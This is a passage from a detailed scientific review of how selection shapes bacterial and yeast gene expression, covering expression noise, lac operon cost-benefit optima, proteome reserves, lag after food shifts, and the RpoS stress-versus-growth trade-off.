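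This requirement is much less demanding than the fourth-root limit, but it concerns a different kind of precision. The error ε is how far the average activity ends up from its earlier level, while the fourth-root limit applies to random variation around an average. In an experiment, *E. coli* cells that were running out of energy in a poor medium adapted more slowly but just as accurately.

Sartori, Granger and colleagues (2014), in *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation*, also calculated the least energy a receptor needs to record a new attractant level in its methyl groups. They found that *E. coli*'s receptors use close to this minimum. This is rare evidence of a system operating near a limit, but the calculation covers only switches between two attractant levels and doesn't show whether saving this energy ever affected fitness.

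### Does noise affect growth?

Selection acts on noise only if noise changes how fast cells multiply. This is difficult to test because most mutations that change a gene's noise also change its average output. Duveau, Hodgins-Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness effects of altering gene expression noise in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, addressed this problem using TDH3, a yeast gene for a glycolysis enzyme. They built 171 variants of its promoter, the stretch of DNA where copying into RNA begins, and used a fluorescent protein to measure each variant's average output and noise.

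They then chose five pairs of variants with similar averages but different noise, and grew each pair in competition in rich medium. When the average was 12, 19 or 59 per cent of normal, the noisier strain grew faster. At 93 and 102 per cent, it grew about 0.1 per cent more slowly. Earlier competitions against a common reference strain had shown no significant effect of noise near the normal level, but those measurements were half as precise.

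This is because the normal level is close to the best one for growth in this medium. When cells' average level is already near the best one, noise can only push them away from it, but when the average is far below, noise brings some cells closer, and those cells divide faster and contribute more of the next generation. Noise therefore helped even in a constant environment, but only when the cells' average was far from the best level. This benefit is separate from the one random variation can provide when environments change.

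TDH3 could be unusual, so Schmiedel, Carey and Lehner combined earlier measurements for 33 yeast genes in *Empirical mean-noise fitness landscapes reveal the fitness impact of gene expression noise* (2019). Doubling the noise while holding average expression at its normal level reduced fitness by 0.9 per cent on average, compared with 1.4 per cent for a twofold change in average expression. The effect of noise was statistically significant for 16 genes and essentially absent for others, such as the gene for the DNA-untangling enzyme TOP1. The genes that tolerated noise least tended to be less noisy in normal yeast, but this correlation was weak. The noise values came from promoters on a plasmid, not at the genes' natural positions, so I trust the general pattern more than the figure for any one gene.

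### How much precision is worth buying?

Near the best level, the loss of fitness from noise is roughly proportional to the variance. Halving the standard deviation therefore removes three quarters of the loss. Halving it again removes three quarters of what remains, which is a quarter as much as the first halving did. Under the fourth-root limit, the second halving also takes 16 times as many extra signals as the first, so each extra signal adds only 1/64 as much fitness. Selection should therefore stop favoring more precision fairly early, except where noise is extremely harmful, as it is for plasmids.

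Cells seem to settle for less precision than they could achieve. A cell can make 1,000 proteins an hour from 100 mRNAs that yield ten each or from one mRNA that yields 1,000. The first option is less noisy but uses more resources. In *Central dogma rates and the trade-off between precision and economy*, Hausser, Mayo and colleagues (2019) estimate that producing a typical yeast gene's mRNA lowers the growth rate by about 0.00004 per hour, which they consider enough for selection to act on.

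They found that yeast, *E. coli*, mouse and human cells hardly ever combine many mRNAs with few proteins from each. Chemistry doesn't prevent this, since a quarter of a set of artificial genes in *E. coli* did exactly that. A model that weighs the cost of mRNA against the harm from noise predicted roughly where the natural genes stop:

| Organism | Lowest usual ratio of translation to transcription | Predicted ratio |
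|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| *E. coli* | 14 | 13 |
| Mouse | 44 | 29 |
| Human | 66 | 60 |

Part of the reason is that protein levels vary by 10 to 30 per cent however much mRNA the cell makes, so beyond some point extra mRNA adds hardly any precision. I find this fairly convincing evidence of selection for economy, because the comparison includes designs that cells can build but rarely use. The evidence would be stronger if someone moved many natural genes into the empty region and measured the loss of fitness.

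Lo and colleagues suggest that cells often make a surplus of protein instead of controlling its amount precisely. In their model, too little of an essential protein stops growth, while an extra mRNA increases the cell's use of resources by less than one part in 100,000. Cells therefore do best by making much more of the protein than they need, so that even those that happen to make unusually little have enough. The model also predicts that essential genes should produce at least one mRNA per cell cycle, and in fast-growing *E. coli* only one essential gene fell below this threshold.

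Lo and colleagues also point to an experiment on the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* that cut essential proteins, one gene at a time, to about a third of their normal levels. Roughly 80 per cent of the strains showed no measurable loss of fitness. Noise may not be the only reason for these surpluses; other researchers explain them as reserves against starvation or a change of food. If noise is the main reason, the surplus should be largest for genes that produce the fewest mRNAs, but as of 2024 nobody had measured this relationship in detail.

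## Does selection in a constant environment tune protein levels to an optimum?

Cells keep more of many essential proteins than they need, which raises doubts about whether selection can set exact amounts. The best-known evidence that it can is Dekel and Alon's *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein* (2005). They measured how much growth *E. coli* loses and gains from one group of proteins, calculated the best level for each supply of food, and then let the bacteria evolve to see whether they would reach it.

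### The cost and benefit of digesting lactose

The proteins come from the lac operon, a set of three neighbouring genes that lets *E. coli* live on lactose, the sugar in milk. LacY, a permease, carries lactose into the cell, and LacZ cuts it into two simpler sugars. The role of the third protein, LacA, is less clear. A repressor normally blocks the genes until lactose arrives, so adding lactose changes both how useful the proteins are and how many the cell makes.

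To separate these effects, Dekel and Alon used IPTG, a molecule that disables the repressor but that the cell can't digest. Cells growing on glycerol with IPTG and no lactose make Lac proteins they can't use. At full expression, these cells grew about 4.5 per cent more slowly than cells without IPTG. To measure the benefit, they kept IPTG high and varied the lactose. With plenty of lactose, full expression added about 17 per cent to the growth rate, before subtracting the growth lost to making the proteins. Since IPTG overrode the repressor, the experiment could test whether selection adjusts a protein's level, but not whether it improves a control circuit.

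Let *z* be the level of Lac proteins divided by the normal strain's level at full expression, and *L* the lactose concentration. As fractions of the growth rate,

cost = *hz*/(1 − *z*/*M*)

benefit = *dz* × *L*/(*L* + *K*).

Here *h* = 0.02 sets the cost at low levels. The cost rises more and more steeply as the level approaches *M* = 1.8, where the cell would run out of the resources it needs to grow. The maximum benefit at *z* = 1 is *d* = 0.17, and *K* = 0.4 millimolar (mM) is the lactose concentration at which the permease works at half its top speed. At *z* = 1 the cost is 0.02/(1 − 1/1.8), which gives the 4.5 per cent.

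Growth is fastest where a little more protein would add exactly as much as it costs. At that point the two slopes are equal, so *dL*/(*L* + *K*) = *h*/(1 − *z*/*M*)², and solving for *z* gives

*z*_opt = *M*(1 − √((*h*/*d*)(*L* + *K*)/*L*)).

With *h*/*d* at about 0.12, the best level is about 0.4 at 0.1 mM lactose, 1.0 at 0.5 mM and 1.2 at 5 mM. Below about 0.05 mM, the formula gives a negative value, so the cell should make no Lac proteins.

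In *Benefit and cost of a protein*, Kushwaha, Liebermeister and colleagues (2026) calculate that the normal strain's full level is best at about 0.6 mM lactose. That alone is poor evidence of tuning, because under the formula every level from 0 to about 1.2 is best at some lactose concentration, and nobody knows which concentrations the operon evolved under.

### Five hundred generations with a fixed food supply

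Dekel and Alon therefore kept populations at seven lactose levels for about 500 generations, with IPTG in every flask. This took three months of daily 100-fold dilutions, according to Gore's MIT lecture on the study, *Microbial Evolution Experiments and Optimal Gene Circuit Design*. Without lactose, Lac expression disappeared because a mutant missing nearly 1,000 DNA letters, including the operon's promoter, took over. Expression hardly changed at 0.5 mM lactose and rose at 2 mM. The other populations also ended near the predicted curve, which passes through about 0.7 at 0.2 mM.

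The bacteria changed how much LacZ they made, but the protein did not become more active per molecule. In strains that had evolved at 0.2 and 5 mM lactose, the reduction in growth caused by the new expression levels still followed the original curve.

The result depended on IPTG, because normal cells without lactose or IPTG make hardly any Lac proteins and would gain almost nothing by losing the genes. With IPTG, losing them increased growth by almost 5 per cent.

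The formulas also give the expected strength of selection. The table compares the normal protein level with the best one. The last column shows how much a mutant with the best level would increase relative to the normal strain over 500 generations if the two differed only in growth rate.

| Lactose (mM) | Best level | Gain in growth over the normal level | Mutant's relative increase in 500 generations |
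|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 per cent | More than a million-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 per cent | About 150-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 per cent | About 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.01 per cent | Almost none |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 per cent | About 5-fold |

A new mutant starts as one cell among millions, and by these numbers only the loss of expression in the absence of lactose had time to spread through a whole population. Yet expression changed at other lactose levels too. Either the real differences in fitness were larger than the formulas imply, or the mutations that spread had other benefits. If they had other benefits, the match with the predicted curve is weaker evidence than it looks. But unrelated benefits would be unlikely to lower expression where lactose was scarce and raise it where lactose was plentiful.

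### Which curve bends?

Gore calls the study very interesting but in some ways misleading, mainly because of the cost curve. Growth rates varied by 3 or 4 per cent between individual cultures, nearly as much as the whole effect. Averaging 48 cultures per point reduces the error to about half a per cent, but a straight line still fits the points fairly well. The curve fits better, but it would in any case because it has an extra parameter.

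Without the bend in the cost curve, no intermediate protein level would be best, because the benefit in the formula is proportional to *z*. If the cost were proportional too, say 0.045*z*, each additional protein would have the same net effect at a given lactose concentration. Cells should then make no Lac proteins below about 0.14 mM lactose and as many as possible above it.

According to Gore, later measurements by the physicist Terry Hwa showed such a straight line for several useless proteins, including LacZ. Kushwaha and colleagues report that growth slows more steeply than a straight line only when useless protein makes up a large share of the cell's total. In Dekel and Alon's formula, by contrast, growth would stop at about 1.7 times the normal full level.

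Other cost curves fitted the measurements about equally well but predicted that cells with plenty of lactose would evolve up to five times the normal level. No population exceeded about 1.3 times the normal level. The evolved levels at high lactose therefore helped determine which cost curve was right, so their agreement with that curve is a less independent test.

Gore suspects that diminishing benefit limited expression. A cell that already has enough sugar gains little from importing more. Venkataraman and Landry (2026), in *Molecular evolution in light of regulatory-coding epistasis*, also show that a benefit that levels off gives an optimum even if the cost rises linearly. For example, with an invented benefit of 0.18*z*/(1 + *z*) and a cost of 0.045*z*, the two slopes are equal at *z* = 1. So an optimum can exist whether the cost curve or the benefit curve bends. But measurements taken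 mostly at levels between 0 and 1 can't reliably locate an optimum beyond that range.

### What the cell is paying for

Biologists also disagreed about where the cost comes from. Stoebel, Dean and Dykhuizen (2008), in *The Cost of Expression of Escherichia coli lac Operon Proteins*, studied strains that made the proteins without lactose. They traced the cost to copying the genes or building the proteins, and ruled out wasted amino acids and harmful activity by the finished proteins. But in fitness measurements on 27 redesigned lac operons, the cost rose in proportion to the permease's activity, and making the proteins was not the main burden.

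Perfeito, Ghozzi and colleagues (2011), in *Nonlinear Fitness Landscape of a Molecular Pathway*, found that both kinds of fitness loss occur and that how much each matters depends on the medium. They grew each of 13 mutants with different Lac levels in competition with a strain that had no lac genes. Without IPTG, the loss of fitness was proportional to the amount of protein. With IPTG, it was much larger and rose more and more steeply as protein levels increased. A strain that lacked only the permease showed just the smaller, proportional loss even with IPTG, so the extra loss came from transport.

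The permease brings in a proton with every IPTG molecule. The cell uses ATP to pump the protons out, and any that remain make its interior more acidic. Lactose did similar harm to a strain that could import it but not digest it. In the normal strain, transport caused about half the total harm, so an experiment that gave the permease nothing to carry would miss that half.

Growth makes the transport cost bend. A growing cell dilutes its proteins and the protons they bring in. If transport slows growth, dilution slows too, the protons become more concentrated, and growth slows further. A simplified version of Perfeito and colleagues' model shows the effect. Let *f* be growth relative to a cell without the pathway, and *u* the import rate in suitable units. If the harm is proportional to *u*/*f*, then *f* = 1 − *u*/*f*, which gives

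*f* = ½(1 + √(1 − 4*u*)).

Growth is 11 per cent slower at *u* = 0.1 and 28 per cent slower at *u* = 0.2. Above *u* = 0.25 the equation has no solution, because the cells can't dilute the protons fast enough to keep growing. Perfeito and colleagues call this edge a fitness cliff. In their full model, it lies far from the normal strain at the IPTG concentrations experimenters usually use.

This could explain the bend in Dekel and Alon's cost curve. They raised expression by adding IPTG, so cells with more permease also had more IPTG to import. The curve may be right for those cultures but a poor guide to how much making protein slows growth in general.

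### Measuring the optimum directly

Poelwijk, Heyning and colleagues (2011), in *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression*, avoided the argument over curves by finding the best level without a formula. They replaced lactose with Pgal, which LacZ can split to release a usable sugar but which doesn't switch on the operon. They could then set the amount of food with Pgal and the protein level with IPTG, and look for the combination at which the cells grew fastest.

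Without Pgal, growth was fastest with no IPTG. With 0.10 mM Pgal, it was fastest at about 5 micromolar IPTG, and with 0.24 mM Pgal, at about 30 micromolar. At higher Pgal concentrations, it was fastest at 200 micromolar IPTG or more, which gives nearly full expression. These results are strong evidence that an intermediate optimum exists, because they don't depend on the shape of either curve.

The researchers then let populations evolve for about 800 generations in fixed mixtures:

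- With plenty of Pgal and no IPTG, the repressor kept expression far too low. Expression rose to the predicted level within about 200 generations, at the same pace in two separate populations.
- With plenty of both, expression was already close to the best level, and it didn't change.
- With plenty of IPTG and no Pgal, the cells were making useless protein. Expression fell as predicted, but the change took several hundred generations longer to appear, although the advantage was at least as large.

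Poelwijk and colleagues attribute the delay to the supply of mutations. Many mutations can raise expression by damaging a repressor or its binding site, while fewer can lower it. Mutations also differ in how much they change expression. Venkataraman and Landry note that duplicating a gene usually doubles the amount of protein, whereas promoter mutations may allow finer changes. A population that needs 20 per cent more of a protein may therefore have to wait for the right kind of mutation.

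All three sequenced clones from the first mixture had the same four-base deletion, which disables the repressor. So these bacteria reached their optimum by losing the ability to switch the operon off. In medium without Pgal, full expression slows growth by about 0.2 doublings an hour, from a normal rate of 1.09, so the mutants would be at a disadvantage as soon as the Pgal ran out.

Selection was weak in some mixtures. At about 0.15 mM Pgal, the best protein level changes sharply with the food supply, but growth hardly depends on the protein level. A population in those conditions could stay far from the optimum for a long time and still grow almost as fast.

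### Other proteins and another species

The lac operon could be a special case, since its proteins are useless without the right sugar. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes ATP, is useful in a wide range of conditions. Kushwaha and colleagues describe experiments that varied its level in *E. coli* on 27 different growth media. On 23 of them, the normal strain grew within 10 per cent of the fastest rate possible at any level of the enzyme.

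That is impressive for a cell that has to adjust the enzyme to each food, but 10 per cent is a loose standard. If a strain grows 10 per cent more slowly than its competitor, its numbers relative to the competitor's fall about a thousandfold in 100 generations. The experiments show that regulation brings the enzyme to roughly the right level, but they don't show that selection has removed every difference it could act on.

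The evidence from yeast is more mixed. *Massively parallel interrogation of the effects of gene expression levels* covers about 100 genes, each at about 100 expression levels spanning a 500-fold range. According to Schmiedel and colleagues, who reused part of the data, the experimenters replaced each gene's promoter with a series of artificial ones, pooled the resulting strains and let them compete. They measured the strength of each promoter separately with a fluorescent protein.

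The relation between expression and growth varied by gene and by medium. In one of the two conditions tested, about 20 per cent of the genes gave faster growth at some expression level other than the natural one. This counts against the idea that yeast maximises growth in every medium, but it doesn't rule out tuning to the conditions in which yeast evolved. A level that is suboptimal in a laboratory medium could be a good compromise across several natural foods, or regulation may never have adapted to that medium.

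For some other genes, the expression level seems to matter little. *Divergent MLS1 Promoters Lie on a Fitness Plateau for Gene Expression* reports no detectable loss of fitness when expression of the yeast gene MLS1 fell by as much as 5.4-fold. Yeast may need the higher level in conditions the experiments did not test, such as spore formation. By contrast, the natural expression level of another gene, LCB2, lies at the edge of a steep drop in fitness.

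The differences may also be too small to measure. In *Hsp70-associated chaperones have a critical role in buffering protein production costs*, an unneeded fluorescent protein that made up 3.7 per cent of yeast's protein lowered fitness by about 2.5 per cent. At the same rate, one that made up 0.1 per cent would lower it by only 0.07 per cent. Most growth experiments would miss an effect that small, but selection in a very large population might still act on it. Related yeasts have conserved the transcription factor binding sites near the gene MLS1, which is some evidence of such selection.

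These cases don't yet establish a general rule. Venkataraman and Landry wrote in June 2026 that biologists still lack a quantitative understanding of how too much or too little of a protein affects fitness across genes and conditions. Until they have one, they have to measure the optimum for each new protein.

### A predicted optimum for a whole metabolism

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, asked the same question about all of a cell's metabolism at once. They used a computer model of the reactions that *E. coli*'s genes make possible. The model requires each substance to be used as fast as it is made and limits how fast reactions can run. Within these constraints, it calculates the reaction rates that give the fastest growth for a given uptake of food and oxygen. They did not adjust the model to fit their experiments.

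On malate, succinate, acetate and glucose, the bacteria used their food about as well as the model predicted they could. On glycerol they did much worse, perhaps because this strain had never had to compete for it. Ibarra and colleagues then grew populations on glycerol, moving them to fresh medium before the food ran out. In 40 days, or about 700 generations, the growth rate at 30 °C rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour and reached the predicted optimum. Two populations followed somewhat different paths to nearly the same endpoint, and another 300 generations brought no change.

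The prediction is striking because the researchers made it before the bacteria evolved. But the model takes the uptake of food and oxygen as given, so it predicts how well a cell uses its food, not how fast the cell can take food in. On the other four foods, the cells started close to the model's optimum but still evolved to grow about a fifth faster, mostly because uptake increased. On glucose, the evolved cells released some of the carbon as acetate. Selection for speed had made them grow faster but less efficiently, in that they got less growth from each unit of food.

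A growth rate can also stop rising before it reaches the highest possible value. *Cumulative Number of Cell Divisions as a Meaningful Timescale* compares *E. coli* populations that evolved on glycerol with and without a mutagen, a chemical that causes extra mutations. Populations without the mutagen levelled off at about 0.64 per hour, while those with it reached 0.74. The slower populations had probably used up the improvements that were easy to find, but ordinary mutation had not produced the further improvements that were possible in time.

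## What do bacteria give up in growth to be ready for change and stress?

Unused Lac proteins slow *E. coli*'s growth, yet ordinary *E. coli* growing on glucose makes a lot of other protein it doesn't seem to use. Some of this protein would help if the food changed or a stress arrived, so the bacterium may be giving up some growth to be prepared. Biologists study this as proteome allocation, or how a cell divides its limited protein among tasks. Here, a cell is more efficient the less growth it loses to protein it doesn't currently need.

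### A budget for protein

Meghrazi and Otto (2026), in *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost*, describe the usual division of the proteome into ribosomes, the metabolic enzymes that supply them with energy and building blocks, and a roughly fixed share for structure and maintenance.

Suppose the fixed share is 40 per cent of the cell's protein. Each 1 per cent put into ribosomes can support a growth rate of 0.03 per hour, and so can each 1 per cent put into enzymes. The two have to keep pace, so the cell grows fastest when it splits the remaining 60 per cent equally between them. It then grows at 0.9 per hour and doubles every 46 minutes.

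If the cell sets aside 6 per cent for enzymes that digest other foods, only 54 per cent is left for growth, and the rate falls to 27 × 0.03 = 0.81 per hour. The 6 per cent reserve lowers the growth rate by 10 per cent because it comes entirely out of the 60 per cent that produces growth. After a day of steady growth, a competitor without the reserve would have increased almost ninefold relative to this cell. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of lost growth to reserve is realistic. According to *A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins*, useless protein slows fast-growing cells by a percentage about one to two times its share of the cell's total protein.

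The same reserve slows growth more on a richer food. If each 1 per cent of enzymes supports growth of 0.06 per hour, the cell grows fastest, at 1.2 per hour, with 40 per cent ribosomes and 20 per cent enzymes. Setting aside 6 per cent then lowers growth by 0.12 per hour, compared with 0.09 on the poorer food. Meghrazi and Otto's fuller model also predicts that making extra structures slows growth more when food is good, whereas traits that mainly use energy slow it less.

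### A third of the protein has no visible benefit

Price, Wetmore and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, estimated the size of the reserve in *E. coli* growing on glucose, covering 86 per cent of its proteins. They measured the burden of each protein by how much of it the cell makes, which they estimated by counting the ribosomes at work on each gene's RNA. To measure the benefit, they grew about 150,000 mutants together for 12 generations. Each mutant had a piece of DNA inserted at a random place, usually disabling a gene, and a DNA barcode that identified it. A gene was useful if its mutants became rarer.

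The researchers found no measurable effect for 2,944 genes, which together accounted for 31 per cent of protein production. Some of these genes look unnecessary only because another gene can do the same job. The two most abundant of their proteins, OmpF and OmpC, both form pores in the outer membrane, and the cell can manage without either one but presumably not without both. Such backups made up 28 per cent of the production of the abundant proteins. Removing the same proportion from the 31 per cent leaves about 22 per cent.

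Price and colleagues then looked at 162 other experiments, with different foods, antibiotics and other conditions. Genes that mattered in at least one of them accounted for 57 per cent of the apparently unnecessary protein production. Price and colleagues describe this protein, about 13 per cent of all the protein the cell makes, as "on standby". If each 1 per cent of protein production spent this way slows growth by 1 to 2 per cent, the total slowdown is 13 to 26 per cent. They also found that yeast in rich medium puts 32 per cent of its protein production into genes with no measurable benefit there.

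### Reserve, waste or a limit of the assay?

The assay can detect a gene's benefit only if losing the gene lowers fitness by at least about 4 per cent per generation. Selection in a large bacterial population can act on differences thousands of times smaller, so many of the 2,944 genes could have small benefits on glucose. But this seems unlikely for some of the most abundant proteins. The enzymes AceA and AceB make up 0.8 per cent of protein production and let the cell grow on acetate, but tracer studies suggest they do nothing during growth on glucose. Another 2 per cent goes to proteins that import amino acids and peptides, which the medium didn't contain. These proteins might recover some that leak out of the cell, but Price and colleagues doubt that the leak is large enough to justify so much protein.

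The protein could also be waste. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* questions whether most bacterial gene regulation is adaptive. A gene may respond to a signal that has little to do with its function, and a laboratory medium may produce combinations of signals that rarely occur in nature. Price and colleagues could attribute only 12 of the 287 most abundant unneeded proteins to a simpler kind of waste, in which an unneeded gene shares a switch with a needed one.

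The best evidence for a reserve comes from the experiments on foods other than glucose. In 82 of these 96 experiments, the genes that the cell needed for the other food but not for glucose were typically at least three times as active on glucose as the median gene. But the proteins they encode are a reserve only if making them early saves time or helps cells survive. Otherwise, a cell growing on glucose could wait to make a protein for using acetate, for example, until it needs it.

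The growth cost is also still an inference. When other researchers removed 14 per cent of *E. coli*'s genome, the bacteria grew no faster. This is weak evidence against a cost, because Price and colleagues estimate that the deleted genes accounted for only 2.6 per cent of protein production, and six of them were useful for growth on glucose.

### Why a change of food stops growth

Balakrishnan, de Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Suboptimal resource allocation in changing environments constrains response and growth in bacteria*, showed that bacteria save time by having the right enzymes early. They grew *E. coli* in a mixture of glucose and acetate. The cells grew at 0.9 per hour until the glucose ran out, stopped for about 3.5 hours, and then grew on acetate at 0.4 per hour. When the researchers made cells produce the enzymes AceA and AceB before the glucose ran out, the pause was shorter.

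The cells detected the change quickly, and RNA for the enzymes they needed increased within five minutes. But with few building blocks coming in, a cell can make very little protein, and all its active genes compete for that small capacity. Forcing the cells to make useless LacZ from the moment the glucose ran out lengthened the lag from 3.9 to 12.2 hours. Normal cells also make many proteins they don't need during the shift, so Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that *E. coli* doesn't optimise its growth here. They think it follows a fixed response that may suit its natural environment better.

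The lag also depends on how fast the cells were growing before. Basan, Honda and colleagues (2020), in *A universal trade-off between growth and lag in fluctuating environments*, moved *E. coli* from various sugars to acetate and similar foods. Cells that had been growing fast on glucose often needed many hours to adapt, much longer than cells that had been growing slowly, for example on the sugar mannose. The same relation held across dozens of conditions, and in yeast and the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*.

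This happens because a cell on glucose breaks sugar into smaller molecules, but on acetate it has to run much of this pathway backwards to build larger molecules from small ones. A fast-growing cell has many enzymes for the forward direction and few for the reverse. Harvard Medical School's *Universal Trade-off*, an account of the study, explains that the forward enzymes keep working after the shift, which burns energy and undoes the work of the reverse enzymes. The cell runs out of the intermediates it needs to make amino acids, so it can hardly make more of the reverse enzymes.

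A short calculation shows why this makes the lag so sensitive to the reserve. Let *z* be the amount of the scarce enzymes divided by the amount the cell will have once it is growing normally on the new food. Omer, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments*, use the equation

d*z*/d*t* = *z*^θ(1 − *z*)/τ,

where τ sets the time scale. If the cell makes new enzymes in proportion to those it already has, θ is 1. They set θ to 2 for a shift like the one from glucose to acetate. The square makes sense if two scarce enzymes work in series, because the second is scarce and also gets little material from the first. Growth is proportional to *z*, so the lag is the total of 1 − *z* over time. Starting from a reserve *z*₀, it comes to

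τ ln(1/*z*₀) if θ = 1, and τ(1/*z*₀ − 1) if θ = 2.

Cutting the reserve from 10 to 5 per cent of the final level lengthens the lag from 2.3τ to 3.0τ in the first case, but from 9τ to 19τ in the second. Suppose the reserve falls linearly with growth rate and reaches zero at 1.1 per hour. A cell growing at 0.9 per hour then has a third of the reserve of a cell growing at 0.5 per hour, and its lag is roughly three times as long.

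*E. coli* grows slowly on mannose, but Omer and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that it could grow almost as fast as it does on glucose if it devoted the same share of its metabolic protein to using mannose. According to Harvard Medical School, some simple mutations also make *E. coli* grow much faster in particular conditions but adapt worse to change. So chemistry alone doesn't force the slow growth. Basan suggests that some foods signal an unstable environment, where caution is an advantage. That is plausible, but if the ancestors of *E. coli* rarely lived on mannose, selection may have had little opportunity to speed up growth on it.

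Other bacteria have the opposite problem. *Glycolysis/gluconeogenesis specialization in microbes is driven by biochemical constraints of flux sensing* reports that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* grows fast on malate and slowly on sugars, and that its pattern of lags is the mirror image of *E. coli*'s. A cell can specialise in either direction, but the paper's model suggests that it can't grow fast, adapt quickly and avoid wasteful cycling in both. (The lag of a population also hides differences between cells, since few of them make the switch at all in the experiments of *Phenotypic bistability in Escherichia coli's central carbon metabolism*.)

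### Slightly worse now, easier to change later

If a cell can shorten its lag by keeping its metabolism closer to what the next food requires, selection might favour a metabolism that is slightly less than optimal for the present food. Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012), in *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, looked for this in nine species of bacteria using fluxes, the rates of reactions inside the cell. Researchers can work out fluxes by feeding cells heavy carbon atoms and tracing where the atoms go.

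Of 54 goals that metabolism might serve, no single goal or pair fitted all 44 sets of fluxes measured in *E. coli*, but a combination of three did: the most ATP per unit of food, the most new cell material per unit of food, and the smallest sum of all fluxes, a rough stand-in for needing few enzymes. All the measured sets lay very close to the Pareto front for these goals, far closer than random sets of fluxes that would also have kept the cell in balance. Fluxes from the other species lay near the front too.

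Schuetz and colleagues chose the three goals because they fitted the data, and it is easier to be near a front with three goals than with one or two. Closeness to the front is therefore modest evidence of optimality on its own. But it isn't guaranteed, since some *B. subtilis* mutants with strongly altered fluxes lay well below the front.

Normal cells also lay slightly below the optimum, in a region where many different flux patterns perform almost equally well. For example, the flux through one enzyme could be anywhere from 3 to 11 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, yet the measured strains clustered around similar values. In calculations, switching to growth in each of four other conditions required large flux changes from the exact optimum, but significantly smaller changes from the measured fluxes. This suggests that the cells give up a little performance in their current condition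 so that they can adapt to others more easily.

Schuetz and colleagues tested this idea on an *E. coli* population that had evolved for 1,000 generations in cultures alternating between glucose and acetate. The population had split into two types, one that grew fast on glucose but switched slowly to acetate, and one that grew more slowly on glucose but switched fast. They predicted that the fast switchers' fluxes on glucose would be closer to those needed on acetate. Measurements on 15 clones confirmed this, and the slow switchers' fluxes had moved further from those needed on acetate than their ancestor's. The two types didn't differ in how far their fluxes were from those needed in conditions they had never met, so the fast switchers had become ready for acetate rather than for change in general.

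Protein measurements also put *E. coli* near a front. *A yield-cost tradeoff governs Escherichia coli’s decision between fermentation and respiration* (Mori, Marinari and De Martino, 2019) compares the food a cell needs for each unit of growth with the enzymes it needs. Slow-growing cells use respiration. As growth speeds up, they shift towards fermentation, which needs more food but less enzyme. The paper's equations set aside a fixed share of protein that includes enzymes for other conditions, so *E. coli* can divide the rest almost optimally and still carry a large reserve.

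Droste, Planqué and Bruggeman (2026), in *On the conditions for shifts in metabolic strategies*, instead let the reserve of protein for future conditions vary. In their model, faster growth uses up this reserve, and fermentation starts only when none is left. The model agrees qualitatively with earlier measurements of the shift. It is harder to reconcile with the 13 per cent of protein that Price and colleagues found on standby on glucose, because *E. coli* growing freely on glucose already ferments part of it and so, in the model, should have no reserve left. Perhaps much of the standby protein belongs to the pool for maintenance and structure, which the model keeps constant.

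### Stress protection against food uptake

When *E. coli* starves, or meets acid or high salt, it relies on RpoS, a sigma factor (like σ32) that controls up to 10 per cent of its genes. Most of the genes for taking up and using food depend on another sigma factor, σ70. *Compensatory Evolution of Gene Regulation in Response to Stress by Escherichia coli* describes the leading hypothesis that the cell has too few RNA polymerases for both. A polymerase that carries RpoS can't work with σ70, so when RpoS increases, the cell makes fewer of the proteins that feed it and takes up less of the scarce food. Making the stress proteins also takes resources.

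Bacteria often lose this protection in a chemostat, a vessel in which fresh medium flows in and culture flows out at a constant rate, so that one nutrient is always scarce. When that nutrient is glucose or nitrogen, mutants without working RpoS rapidly displace normal cells. They can take over within ten generations if the population starts with a lot of RpoS. These mutants make more of the proteins that capture glucose at low concentrations.

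The advantage depends on the strain. In *The constancy of global regulation across a species*, several *E. coli* strains grew in glucose-limited chemostats at 0.1 per hour. Two strains with high RpoS levels accumulated many mutants within three days, or about ten generations. The laboratory strain MG1655, which already has little RpoS, accumulated none. But another strain with little RpoS also accumulated mutants quickly, so the RpoS level doesn't fully explain the difference. In *RpoS role in virulence and fitness in enteropathogenic Escherichia coli*, a mutant of one strain outnumbered its normal parent ten to one after a day with little phosphate, while the mutant of a disease-causing strain did slightly worse than its parent.

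The effect of RpoS also depends on the food. *RpoS impacts global gene expression and carbon source utilization in Escherichia coli* found that *rpoS* mutants of another disease-causing strain respired less on sugars but more on amino acids. RpoS therefore helps the cell use some foods and doesn't simply trade nutrition for protection.

Snyder, Gordon and Stoebel (2012), in *Escherichia coli Lacking RpoS Are Rare in Natural Populations of Non-Pathogens*, found that only 2 per cent of a diverse collection of wild *E. coli* lacked RpoS. Some other collections contained more than 20 per cent without it, but storing and growing bacteria in a laboratory can itself select for such mutants, and researchers had handled this collection carefully to avoid that. The rarity of these mutants in the wild, in contrast to the chemostats, suggests that *E. coli* there meets stress, or foods that require RpoS,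 often enough for the benefits of RpoS to outweigh the lost growth. The chemostat mutants are narrowly adapted to an environment where one nutrient is always scarce and there is little other stress.

### When a long lag saves cells

A lag delays growth, but it can also protect bacteria when the environment contains something that kills only growing cells, as the antibiotic ampicillin does. In *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations*, Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues (2014) exposed *E. coli* to high doses of ampicillin for a fixed time, let the survivors grow, and repeated the cycle.

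Yong (2014), in *Sleeping Through the Blitz*, reports that bacteria repeatedly exposed to ampicillin for three, five or eight hours evolved average lags of 3.5, 5.1 and 10 hours, respectively, before they started to grow. At first about one cell in 1,000 survived an exposure, and after ten cycles about one in ten did. Mutations in three genes delayed the start of growth, but once the evolved bacteria were growing, they were as sensitive to ampicillin as their ancestors. The delay also protected them from a second antibiotic, norfloxacin.

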